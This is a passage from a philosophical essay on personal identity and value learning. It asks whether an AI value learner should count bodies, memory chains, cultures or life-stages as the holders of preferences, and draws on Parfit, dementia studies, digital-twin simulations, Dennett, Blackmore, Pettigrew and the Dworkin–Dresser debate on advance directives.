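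The drawback is that the number of people now sitting in Dave's chair depends on what a machine does next year. Parfit raised another objection. Suppose the Oslo emulation fails after a day and the Lima one runs for forty years. Before the scan, two people shared Dave's wish for a long life, and only one of them got one. Lewis answered that the shared stage can only wish for something on behalf of both, such as that at least one of them lives on. This seems a strange way to describe an ordinary man's hope not to die.

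Parfit himself concludes that what matters is Relation R, not identity. Relation R is his name for psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and Dave has it to both emulations. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a man is about to die, but his replica will live for another forty years. The man's prospects are nearly as bad as ordinary death if identity is what matters, but about as good as ordinary survival if Relation R is. Chalmers drew on this idea when he treated a harmless scan as branching.

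Butler would have said that the conclusion leaves people with no reason to care about tomorrow. He thought that on Locke's view our present self has no interest in what happens to us then. Parfit (1982) answers that the continuities must matter on anybody's view, because someone who kept their identity but lost every link of memory and intention could not plan, act or even think.

Parfit's argument is a good one about what people have reason to want, but a value learner is trying to find out what they *do* want. If Dave cares about being one of the people in the future, and not just about somebody continuing his plans, the argument doesn't change the data about his preferences. A system that gave him two emulations and no survival would be acting on a philosopher's preference rather than Dave's. A system using extrapolated volition could predict whether Dave would accept the argument after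 thinking about it. People who have read Parfit disagree about the argument, so the prediction could differ between users. How much weight the two emulations' own wishes should have afterwards is a separate problem.

A theory of persons may not need to cover imagined machines that copy people. In their lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb ask why a theory that tells us what to do across realistic life events isn't good enough, especially if such machines turn out to be impossible. They suggest that personal identity may be a biological reality, since any conceivable process that preserves a mind may have to preserve some of its body. This objection is strong for a system that serves people today, because nobody can currently be copied. It is weaker for a system that might advise people on whether to build a copying machine. Illness also already separates memory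 from character, without any imagined technology.

### Losing memories and keeping tastes

In 1985 a viral infection damaged the brain of Clive Wearing, a British musician, and left him unable to remember an experience for more than about half a minute. He could still read music, play the piano and conduct. He greeted his wife with delight whenever she came into the room, even if she had been gone only a few minutes. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries where he had written the same thing.

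According to Locke's test, Wearing became a new person several times an hour. Chains of memory can connect him over longer periods, but the result depends on how much time each link has to span. He could remember the last few seconds, so a chain of very short links would make him the same person throughout a waking morning, but it would break when he fell asleep. If each link has to span a whole day, as in Parfit's definition, the chain contains almost no memories of events.

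Wearing's love of his wife, his taste in music and his skill at the keyboard all lasted, and Parfit counts these as direct links too. Whether there are enough of them to make him the same person depends on how they are counted. If a lifelong love of music is one link and each remembered breakfast is another, the loss of thousands of breakfast memories will outweigh the love of music. A designer who wants to say that Wearing remained one person, as nearly everyone would, must give some links more weight than others.

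A value-learning system should arguably give tastes and attachments more weight than memory, because they are what it is trying to learn. An assistant that knew what Wearing liked before his illness would still have known a great deal about how to please him afterward. It would have made serious mistakes if it had asked him to confirm which records were his, since he disowned his diary minutes after writing it. But memory also affects what people want. A man who cannot remember this morning cannot spend a year writing an opera, and his earlier wish to write one no longer guides what he does.

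### What makes a patient seem like someone else

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person. The volunteers came from online support groups, and about three quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. 114 patients had Alzheimer's disease, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, and served as a comparison group.

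Each relative rated the patient's symptoms, including memory loss, and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. The researchers compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity and humour. Relatives also answered four questions about identity, including how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases did not differ significantly in how much they interfered with daily life, so general severity does not explain the pattern.

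The researchers then estimated the contribution of each kind of change while holding the others constant. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that each additional standard deviation of moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived identity change. The coefficient was 0.15 for difficulty with language and close to zero for memory loss and changes in the non-moral traits.

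This challenges the view that a person is mainly a chain of memories, though the evidence on memory is less clear than the evidence on morality. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, and the sample was too small to tell whether that was due to chance. Strohminger and Nichols also mention earlier studies with conflicting results on whether losing autobiographical memories affects patients' own sense of self. Their own study measured how patients seemed to others at a single point in time, and relied on relatives' recollections of how the patients used to be.

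When relatives call a patient a stranger, they may mean only that he has changed terribly. The results show that moral change matters a great deal for recognition and relationships, but they cannot by themselves show that it ends one person and starts another.

People usually assume that someone who changes religion or politics is still the same person. If identity does outlast values in this way, a value-learning system can treat the person as staying the same while their values change. The families' answers suggest, however, that some values help make someone the person they are.

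The two views conflict less if one distinguishes kinds of change. A woman who gives up her religion after years of doubt has changed a value, usually for reasons connected to her other beliefs. A man whose frontal lobes are failing may lose all capacity to care about others, and his earlier values play no part in that change. On Parfit's account, each remains the same person if enough links survive from day to day. The account gives moral links no extra weight, although a designer could add it.

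Copying the families' judgements about whether someone is still the same person would be risky. In a 2015 experiment, Kevin Tobia found that people were more likely to say someone was no longer the same person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better. If the families' judgements work the same way, they partly express approval. A system that copied them would treat a cruel man who became kind as the same person, but a kind man who became cruel as a new one. It would also need its own moral views to classify changes as better or worse.

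Even without that asymmetry, giving values a role in identity changes how a learner has to work. The formula for adding up preferences assumed that the system could first collect the data Dᵢ belonging to person i and then estimate uᵢ, what that person wants. But if values help determine who i is, the system needs some information about uᵢ before it can decide which data belong in Dᵢ.

Suppose a man was generous and careful until he developed frontotemporal dementia, and now lies to his wife and spends their savings on himself. A value-learning system could conclude that his preferences have changed, and help him spend the money. It could treat his recent choices as symptoms that reveal nothing about what he wants, and protect the savings. Or it could conclude that he is now a different person, in which case the savings may not be his. His choices alone do not show which interpretation is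 correct, and the answer also affects whether instructions he signed before the illness should still govern his care.

Statisticians often estimate two unknowns together, and a program could do the same with a person's values and the boundaries of that person. It could begin by assuming one person per body, estimate the values, check whether any break in them is large enough to count as a new person, and repeat until the answers stop changing. The result would depend on how large a break the designer required, and Parfit's work suggests there is probably no correct threshold.

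### Learners built from records of a life

Researchers already build programs that imitate particular people from records of what they have said. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story and moving on to their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers gave a language model a participant's transcript and asked it to answer new questions as that participant would. The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

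Participants also answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. These are the results for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the participant's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
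| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People are not perfectly consistent, so 79.5 per cent is a reasonable benchmark. With the interview, the model got about halfway from the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to that benchmark. Adding survey answers took it about two thirds of the way. This is a substantial result for a two-hour interview. Some of the authors have a financial interest in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although Park and colleagues state that they designed the study before the company was founded.

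The simulations were much less successful at predicting choices about money. In five economic games with real payments, the interviews did not improve predictions. The average error was 0.28 with interviews on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic facts and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone did just as well as using the interviews. This may be the paper's most important finding for value learning, because people's opinions about themselves are a poor substitute for evidence of what they do when they have something to lose.

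Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used each person's answers to more than 500 questions to build a "digital twin", a simulation of that person. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, they compared the twins' answers with those of the people they simulated and found an average correlation of only 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734.

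Part of the gap between the two projects comes from how they calculated correlations. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's group calculated them across questions for each participant, while Peng's group calculated them across participants for each question. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 5, 4 and 1, and Ben answers 5, 2 and 1. A model that answers 5, 3 and 1 for both has a correlation of 0.96 with each of them, because its answers reflect which questions people tend to agree with. But it gives the same answer for both on the only question where they differ, so its answers don't distinguish Ann from Ben.

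The two groups also used different tests. Park's group mostly asked established survey questions on subjects close to those of the interviews. They removed near-duplicates, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. Peng's group used many new experiments, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, where a person's earlier answers might have little bearing. A better language model doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in results, since Peng's group also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the average correlation above 0.232.

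Peng's group found that their digital twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate. They call this fault, one of several they found, "insufficient individuation". Park and colleagues later found the same fault in simulations given only demographic facts, but not in those given interviews and surveys, which matched the participant 73 per cent of the time and the generic model 64 per cent. Rich records can therefore distinguish individuals, at least on questions about attitudes. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for the wider range of tasks that Peng's group used.

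Other work suggests that collecting more data is not enough. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person. It also describes a separate benchmark on which telling an ordinary chatbot to adopt someone's persona did not improve predictions about that person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) proposes having a program learn which of a person's earlier answers matter for a given decision, and tests the idea on choices about product prices. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) treats digital twins' responses as predictions, not human observations, and examines how much human data they could save.

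None of these projects tests the memory criterion itself, because the researchers always knew which records came from which participant. They do show that a system that inferred the number of people from its own models of them would count too few wherever the models resembled each other more than the people did. The system would therefore need a separate record of whose data were whose, which it could not get from the models. Even a good match would not make a twin the same person. The best simulations matched participants' answers almost as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, but they had only a few thousand words about each participant's life and none of the participant's intentions.

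Much of what the simulations got right was not specific to the individual. On most of these questions, many other Americans gave the same answer as the participant. A model that gave every participant the sample's most common answer would have matched about three quarters as many of their answers as the participants themselves did when asked a second time.

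## The person as a bearer of culture

People often resemble those around them because they learned from the same parents, schools and churches. The culture criterion therefore identifies people by the memes they carry. A meme, a term Richard Dawkins coined in 1976, is an idea, norm or habit that spreads from person to person by copying. A tradition, such as Methodism or Catalan cooking, is a large set of memes that people tend to pass on together.

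### Three claims that sound alike

Tom and Will are brothers from a Quaker family, and both refuse to fight in a war. A modest claim about culture is that it is the source of their values, and that they got their pacifism from the Quakers. A bolder claim is that Tom *is* the collection of ideas he carries, so he would no longer exist if he lost enough of them. An even bolder claim is that Tom and Will are two copies of one thing, Quakerism, and that a system should record the preferences of Quakerism and ignore the two men.

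People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but none of them implies another. Tom also got his accent from his family, but he could lose it during a few years abroad and no one would doubt that he was still the same person. So a trait can come from a culture without making someone the person he is.

Identifying Tom by his memes still makes the individual the unit, rather than the tradition, because his whole collection almost certainly differs from everyone else's. Will's differs, for example, because he supports another football club. There are 2³³ ways to answer 33 yes-or-no questions, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Real answers cluster, so people would use far fewer of these combinations, but a long enough questionnaire would still give nearly everyone a separate entry. A questionnaire limited to religion and mother tongue would give millions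 of people the same entry. The number of persons under this definition therefore depends on how many questions the designer chooses to ask.

Treating people as *partly* one unit seems to avoid this, but it needs a measure of overlap. If Tom and Will carry 100 memes each and share 80, they have 120 different memes between them, so their overlap could be defined as 80/120, or two thirds. But high overlap between neighbours does not guarantee high overlap across a whole chain. Each village on a long trade route may share most of its customs with the next, while the villages at the two ends share almost none. Philosophers solved a similar problem about memory by allowing overlapping chains of memories, so that an old general can be the same person as the boy he no longer remembers being. The same solution would make everyone on the trade route one person, and probably all of humanity too, since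 traders and migrants connect nearly all cultures.

### The self as a story

One source for the idea that a self is partly made of words is *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) compares a self to an object's centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, but it is not one of the chair's atoms. Even if an engine's centre of gravity followed the same path as one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that it *was* that atom. Dennett thinks a self is a similar abstraction, a point around which we organise our interpretation of what somebody does. He calls searching the brain for it a category mistake.

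Dennett imagines a machine that writes novels and has no consciousness. It prints a story beginning "Call me Gilbert". Engineers then give it wheels and a camera, and the story starts to match what happens to the machine. If somebody hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit in the story. If somebody locks it in a closet, it prints a request for help. Readers can understand Gilbert and even rescue him, although no self invented him. Dennett proposes that human brains produce autobiographies in much the same way, and that the self is their main character.

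This theory usually gives each body one self. The exceptions are people whose behaviour makes much better sense as the story of two characters. Dennett interprets some cases of multiple personality this way, though he suspects that eager therapists helped create most of the extra characters. People get their language and many of the plots of their stories from their culture, but nothing in the essay implies that people who share a culture, such as a million Catholics, are one self.

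The essay's discussion of unsettled questions about fictional characters matters more for value learning. There is no answer to whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because Conan Doyle's text doesn't settle it. John Updike could have settled open questions about his character Rabbit Angstrom by writing another novel about Rabbit's youth, and Dennett thinks that people also become more definite as they face new questions. If he is right, a man who has never thought about whether he wants burial or cremation may have no preference for a system to discover. Asking him may lead him to form one, and he is likely to borrow it from his church or his family.

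Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks Dennett didn't take his comparison of the self to a centre of gravity far enough, and places the centre in a person's psychology instead of their narrative. This would suit a value learner better, since people leave much of what they want out of the stories they tell about themselves. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, objects that if real selves don't exist, narratives cannot create them. Dennett could reply that he only claimed the self is a useful fiction. That may be enough for predicting what somebody will do, but it is less satisfying as an account of whom a system should benefit, because a fiction has no needs.

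### The self as a complex of memes

In *Meme Machines and Consciousness*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (1999) argues that the self is a memeplex, a group of memes that people copy more successfully together than they would separately. Her main examples of memeplexes are religions and political ideologies, and she calls the self the "selfplex". People soon forget most of the ideas they hear in a day, but once somebody thinks of an idea as "my belief", she defends it in arguments and so passes it on. Likewise, somebody who has decided to go to Bali collects brochures, reads books and buys pictures of the place. Ideas that become attached to the word "I" therefore spread better than others, and the selfplex grows.

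This theory does not support counting traditions. In a conference abstract, Blackmore describes the selfplex as a large collection of memes using a *single* body, which again gives one self per body. She also quotes Dennett's description of a person as a certain kind of animal furnished, or infested, with memes, which requires an animal as well as the memes.

Blackmore states that much of the mind contains no memes. People do not copy the taste of a meal, the sight of a landscape or a hearty laugh from anyone, nor do they copy what they learn alone by trial and error. A woman who fears dogs because one bit her has a strong preference that did not come from any tradition. Two people with the same memes could therefore want different things, and a system that identified them by their memes would miss the difference. The figure of 100 memes for Tom was only a stipulation, and a system would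 struggle to list a person's memes because, as Blackmore admits, they do not correspond to any easily definable kind of information.

Her view also raises the question of which wants a learner should serve. Dennett regards the self as a harmless and useful illusion. Blackmore thinks it is the centre of human suffering, because it is never satisfied, and she recommends meditation to weaken it. If she is right, a system that records sentences beginning "I want" is collecting the desires she hopes people will drop. A system following extrapolated volition would have to predict whether people would agree with her after long reflection, and then decide whether to count the wishes they have now or the few they would have left.

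### Where values come from, and where to look for them

Some writers on AI safety have said that values have humans, instead of humans having values. This figure of speech suggests that a person may hold a norm less because they chose it than because it spreads well. Schools, advertisers, churches and friends all influence what people value. Professing a value may also signal membership in a group. A congregation can check that somebody says he loves God above all else more easily than it can check that he lives accordingly. A value-learning system that took such a statement at face value would treat evidence of his group membership as evidence of his goals.

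One speculative account, which draws on neuroscience and machine learning, describes how the brain could absorb a culture's concepts. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns a web of associated concepts, largely by predicting the language and behaviour it encounters. The concept of fairness, for example, gets its meaning from the words and episodes that surround it. Rewards such as food and approval attach good or bad feelings to parts of the web, and people then guide their behaviour partly by talking to themselves using these concepts. Basic drives give little guidance to someone who is fed and safe, so such a person relies on learned concepts. If this is roughly right, a system trained on a society's writings may already have that society's concept of fairness without any brain scans. But it would lack information about how much a particular member cares about fairness when it conflicts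 with loyalty to a friend.

This bears on the more general question of which part of the world a value learner should examine. A person's brain seems promising, but its state at one moment doesn't contain everything the learner needs. A girl of fifteen may become a nurse because of what she sees in a hospital at nineteen. A perfect scan at fifteen might show how she revises her goals in response to experience, but the learner would also need to know what she will experience, and that information is in the hospital. So the evidence about a person extends well beyond her skin. This doesn't mean that the person does. A man's flat can provide evidence about him without being part of him.

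*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to look at the community. It is about how people know what is appropriate, which differs between an office, a family and a group of friends. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a community-wide, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. That pattern does not belong to any single member. In the theory, as Moore and Gottlieb quote it in *Alignment*, someone deciding what to do asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Her answers depend heavily on roles that other people taught her.

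A learner that ignored norms could badly misread behaviour. Suppose ten colleagues all want to leave at five, but each stays until seven because anyone who leaves earlier attracts remarks. They appear to like working long hours. A system that modelled the disapproval separately could work out that none of them does. Leibo and colleagues note that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

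Their theory does not support treating a society as one person. They reject the idea that everyone in a society shares some deep objective that better information would reveal. In their view, societies hold together despite disagreements that no argument could remove, because they have ways of resolving conflicts. A system that represented a whole society as one person would have no conflicts to resolve, since a conflict needs at least two parties.

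### The case for genes

Opponents of this view hold that people share values mainly because they share genes. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the set of evolved adaptations people have about outcomes. It includes a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, and the wish to take all the money in every bank vault in town. It also includes evolved compromises that let people live together, such as a sense of fairness, and that lead them to accept that most of that money isn't theirs.

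Societies settle the balance between individual freedom and group cohesion differently, and the essay's author accepts that evolved values still leave culture room to make such choices within a certain range. In a comment below the essay, he suggests that some of these differences could be adaptations too. If people who grew up in a society under threat reliably gave more weight to cohesion, the evolved value would be a conditional rule, something like "care more about cohesion if your childhood was dangerous". Members of two cultures could then disagree while having the same underlying value. His definition does not cover cases where people simply disagree.

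Blackmore would say that this ties culture too closely to biological evolution. She argues that once people could imitate, ideas began to spread because they were easy to copy, whether or not they helped anyone have children. In passages that Moore and Gottlieb quote, Leibo and colleagues go further and deny that people build their complex ethics on top of any shared human core. This seems too strong. Every society has to deal with hunger, pain and children who need years of care, and these shared problems probably give people some values in common. But the essay concedes a weakness on the evolutionary side, where much of the field consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test.

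The dispute has only a limited effect on how to count people. If two strangers agree because of their genes, their agreement is not evidence that they share a culture, so it gives no reason to merge them on cultural grounds. Merging people by shared genetic values would make the whole species one unit, which nobody in the debate proposes. The essay recommends counting every member of society equally, for reasons of fairness.

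### How much a culture predicts

Members of a culture differ in what they want, which weakens the case for treating a culture as a unit. In 2011 Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz examined this with three sets of surveys, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and most of the variation was between individuals living in the same country. Only values to do with conformity looked like good candidates for something the people of one country share and others don't. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

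A person's nationality can be a weak guide to what she wants. Suppose differences between countries account for a tenth of the total variance in some value. The typical gap between two people from the same country is then √0.9, or about 95 per cent, of the typical gap between two people from different countries.

These surveys do not rule out a large role for culture. A country contains many cultures, and a family or congregation may shape its members far more than nationality does. People may also endorse the same value but disagree about what it requires. Two couples in different countries may both rate "honouring one's parents" very highly, though only one expects to choose their daughter's husband. Agreement across countries also doesn't show that genes are responsible, since people everywhere face similar problems and copy one another's ideas.

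Ratings of chatbots show a similar mixture of group and individual differences. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 live conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. They linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, because they expected people to disagree within cultures as well as between them. The models' rankings depended partly on who was rating and what they had chosen to talk about. A company that chose a model using one narrow group's ratings could therefore give everyone else a model they like less. This is a good reason to collect ratings from many cultures and to keep each rater's data separate. A developer who stored only national averages could not tell how much people within each country disagreed.

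Group labels are even less useful for simulating individuals. In Park and colleagues' study, using demographic facts barely improved on giving everyone the sample's most common answer, while using interviews helped much more. All the participants lived in the United States, so the comparison provides little evidence about differences between distant cultures, but it suggests that a description of someone's group is a poor substitute for asking that person.

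Language models also tend to portray groups as more uniform than they are. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson showed this in 2025 by comparing four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They trace the problem to how the models are trained. Text rarely comes labeled with its author's identity, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may repeat what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which narrows the range of answers. Wang and her colleagues could reduce these faults but not remove them. The models they used are no longer current, but Park and colleagues found a similar fault in a recent model given only demographic facts.

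A learner that relied on such a model to represent a culture would get a narrowed version of it, written partly by outsiders. This version would first lose the people who disagree with their neighbours.

### From modelling a culture to counting it

The argument for making cultures the unit of value learning can be set out like this:

1. People acquire most of their values from a culture.
2. Members of a culture acquire largely the same values.
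3. A value learner should model whatever produces the preferences it is trying to learn.
4. So a value learner should model cultures.
5. Whatever produces a preference is the one that has it.
6. So the entries on a value learner's list should be cultures.

The opening premise is plausible for rules about marriage or worship, but much less plausible for the wish to be warm or the fear of dogs. The survey evidence counts against the claim that members of a culture want largely the same things, at least when the culture is as large as a country.

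The advice to model cultures is still good, because it helps a system that knows little about somebody. Statisticians often combine an individual's data with a group average. If the system has seen a person make n choices, its best estimate of how much she likes something is roughly

λ × (average from her own choices) + (1 − λ) × (average for her culture), where λ = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

Here τ² is how much members of the culture differ from one another, and σ² is how much a single choice varies by chance. Suppose τ² is 1 and σ² is 4. After one choice λ is 0.2, so the system treats her mostly as a typical member of her culture. After 36 choices λ is 0.9, and the system relies mostly on her own choices. Those choices would have no effect only if τ² were zero, meaning that members of the culture did not differ at all. She has her own entry throughout the calculation, and the system can use her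 culture as a first guess about her without adding the culture to the list.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that a preference belongs to whatever produced it. An advertising campaign can make a man want a particular car, but that doesn't mean the agency wants him to have it, and the agency would gain nothing from his driving it. Culture is a larger influence than an advertisement, so the claim is worth testing on people with a complicated relation to their culture.

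Moore and Gottlieb quote the philosopher Bernard Williams on Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. A system that treated the Wingrave tradition as the holder of preferences would find only one preference in the household, for enlisting. A defender of the culture criterion could reply that Owen's hatred of the army came from another tradition, perhaps through books, and that this other tradition holds the preference. But then the system would be assigning Owen to a tradition by what he wants, and sorting people by preference already gave absurd results. Owen would also be the one in danger if he enlisted, whichever tradition his hatred came from.

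A convert causes a different problem. At thirty a man belongs to a strict church and asks for a church funeral. At forty he leaves and asks for a secular one. If the earlier preference belongs to the church's tradition, his departure hasn't changed it, because the church still exists and still favours church funerals. It is natural to say that he changed his mind, but that requires a person who had one preference and later had another. Explaining what is wrong with forced conversion also requires such a person. If a sect uses threats and isolation to replace a woman's values, a list of traditions shows that one lost a member and another gained one, but it omits the woman who was wronged.

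The migrant is the hardest case because she belongs fully to two cultures. A woman who grew up in Ghana and works in Germany may speak Twi with her mother and German with her colleagues, and she may give different answers about family duty in the two languages. Some evidence for such shifts comes from experiments that Ying-yi Hong and colleagues published in 2000. Chinese students in Hong Kong who knew Western culture well saw either Chinese or American symbols, then explained why one fish was swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen Chinese symbols gave more weight to the influence of the other fish. The experiments tested how the students explained behavior, not what they wanted, but they suggest that one person can switch between two cultural outlooks.

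She has one salary, and each month she weighs Ghanaian norms against German ones to decide how much of it to send home. A value learner needs to know how she weighs them in order to help her. A defender of the culture criterion might split her into two part-persons, one in each tradition, but that would leave out this weighing. Even the view that values have humans implies that a person is not identical to her values. Its defenders describe a person as a vessel in which values come and go, and they point out that someone's sense of being the same person usually outlasts most of the values they have held.

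A model can give culture a large role in what a person wants without letting it replace her. *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment* (Sama, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated agents whose sense of self can include other agents, groups and abstract values. Each of these has a distance d from the agent, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly concern fades with distance. The agent scores a choice by averaging its value to everything the agent identifies with, giving each a weight of γᵈ. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the migrant places herself at distance 0 and her home village at distance 3. Her own weight is 1 and the village's is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If keeping her money is worth 10 to her and −10 to the village, keeping it scores (10 − 5.1)/1.51, or about 3.2. She would still keep it, but the score would be 10 if she considered only herself. If she placed the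 village at distance 0 too, the score would fall to zero.

The model also separates identifying with a value from conforming. In a simulation of 500 commuters choosing between bus and taxi, Sama and colleagues let agents identify with values such as frugality, which mainly favours low cost, and idealism, which mainly favours low carbon emissions. They could also add a bonus for making the same choice as an agent's neighbours. An agent might therefore take the bus to save money, to protect the climate or because its neighbours do, and a learner that observed only the agent's journeys could not identify the reason.

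Sama and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated agents, and they themselves chose the weights that connect values to costs and emissions. The calculation for the migrant also depends on the figure of −10 for the village. To get that figure, somebody has to work out what her money is worth there, presumably by adding up what it would do for each villager, which requires a list of villagers.

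## Units smaller than a whole life: earlier and later selves, and parts of one mind

Even a correct list of villagers may not be detailed enough. One villager's file could contain what he wanted at twenty, what he wanted at sixty, and what he did on evenings when he was torn between two things. If he loved dancing at twenty and silence at sixty, pooling this data would hide both preferences, just as pooling the flatmates' data hid theirs. Counting brains separated the flatmates, but it can't separate preferences that belong to one brain. The system has to determine which stage of the man's life, or which part of his mind, each piece of data describes.

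Sotala criticizes utility functions as a model of human values partly because they do not explain how values change and have difficulty representing an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Turchin and Denkenberger report an example of Armstrong's in which the passage of time alone creates a conflict. Someone does not want to live past a hundred, but every year he wants to live until the next. On his hundredth birthday, a system that serves him must go against either his preference about his life as a whole or his wish that morning to live another year.

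### Votes for earlier and later selves

*Parfit and the Russians* quotes a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in which a young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and wants her to think, if he loses them, that he has ceased to exist.

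In middle age he does ask her. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that her promise still binds her, because the young man she made it to is no longer there to release her from it. Neither the brain criterion nor the memory criterion supports her view, since her husband has the same brain and an unbroken chain of memories. Her view depends on connectedness, the direct links between different times in a life, which can be few between its two ends even when the life is continuous. Parfit (1973) had already suggested in *Later selves and moral principles* that different views of identity support different moral claims.

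A critic can reply that asking your wife to treat you as dead doesn't make you dead. If it did, anyone could control their older self by declaring their present opinions essential to who they are.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would give all the selves a say. He wrote the book after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. As he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, his current values might favour staying child-free while the values he would have as a parent favoured adopting. He proposes to treat himself as a collective made up of different selves. Each self is a person-stage, meaning a person during one short stretch of life treated as a unit of its own, and the right choice maximises a weighted sum over past, present and future selves:

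V(x) = Σₜ wₜ uₜ(x)

This is the same calculation as the sum over persons, with stages of one life in place of people. Suppose a woman's present self prefers option A by 3 points, and two later selves prefer option B by 2 points each. With equal weights, B wins by 4 to 3. If the weights fall from 1 to 0.7 to 0.4 as the selves become less connected to the present one, B gets 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2 and A wins by 3 to 2.2. With the present self's weight fixed at 1, A wins whenever the two later weights add up to less than 1.5.

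Weights of this kind change as the woman moves from one stage of her life to the next. When she reaches the second stage, that stage has a weight of 1 and its neighbours have 0.7 each. A now gets 2.1 and B gets 3.4. A system that recalculated would try to undo the choice it had recommended, even though everyone's preferences had turned out as it expected. Equal weights avoid this problem, but they let selves who are barely connected to her outvote her on how she lives now.

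Giving a later self low weight also seems to excuse neglecting it. A boy who takes up smoking may have few psychological links to the man he becomes, who will get cancer. Parfit answers that imprudence can then be wrong in the same way as harming someone else. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, discusses the objection that a self who does not exist yet cannot hold claims against anyone. That objection is too broad if it would also permit burying a bomb that will go off under children born next year.

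Choices that determine which later selves will exist are harder to deal with. If Pettigrew adopts a child, his later selves may be glad he did, and if he doesn't, they may be glad he didn't. Pettigrew discusses a related worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. People may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. Later approval is therefore weak evidence that a system helped someone, unless they would also have approved if their values hadn't changed.

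### A contented patient and an old directive

Advance directives raise the same question about real patients. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed mystery novels but didn't keep her place in them, and who painted nearly the same picture every day. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had met. Ronald Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

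Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should respect the document. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting class, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the standards of the person living it. She can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one available. Respecting her autonomy means letting her shape her life, including its end.

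Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that many people take life a day at a time and have no such plan. Healthy people who sign directives may have a poor idea of what dementia will be like, and by the time they find out, they can no longer revise the document. Drawing on Parfit, Dresser adds that if the disease has destroyed most of the psychological links between Margo and the woman who signed, Margo may be no closer to her than to a stranger, and it is unclear why that woman should decide whether Margo lives.

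Dworkin needs the earlier and later Margo to be one person, since nobody may refuse antibiotics on a stranger's behalf. They are one person by the brain criterion, and probably by the memory criterion too, because the decline was slow and each day had strong links to the day before. Dresser's point about identity therefore works only if the stages of a life matter separately. Her other points don't depend on identity. A woman can be mistaken about her own future, and a designer who was sure Margo was the same person would still have to decide what to do about the pneumonia.

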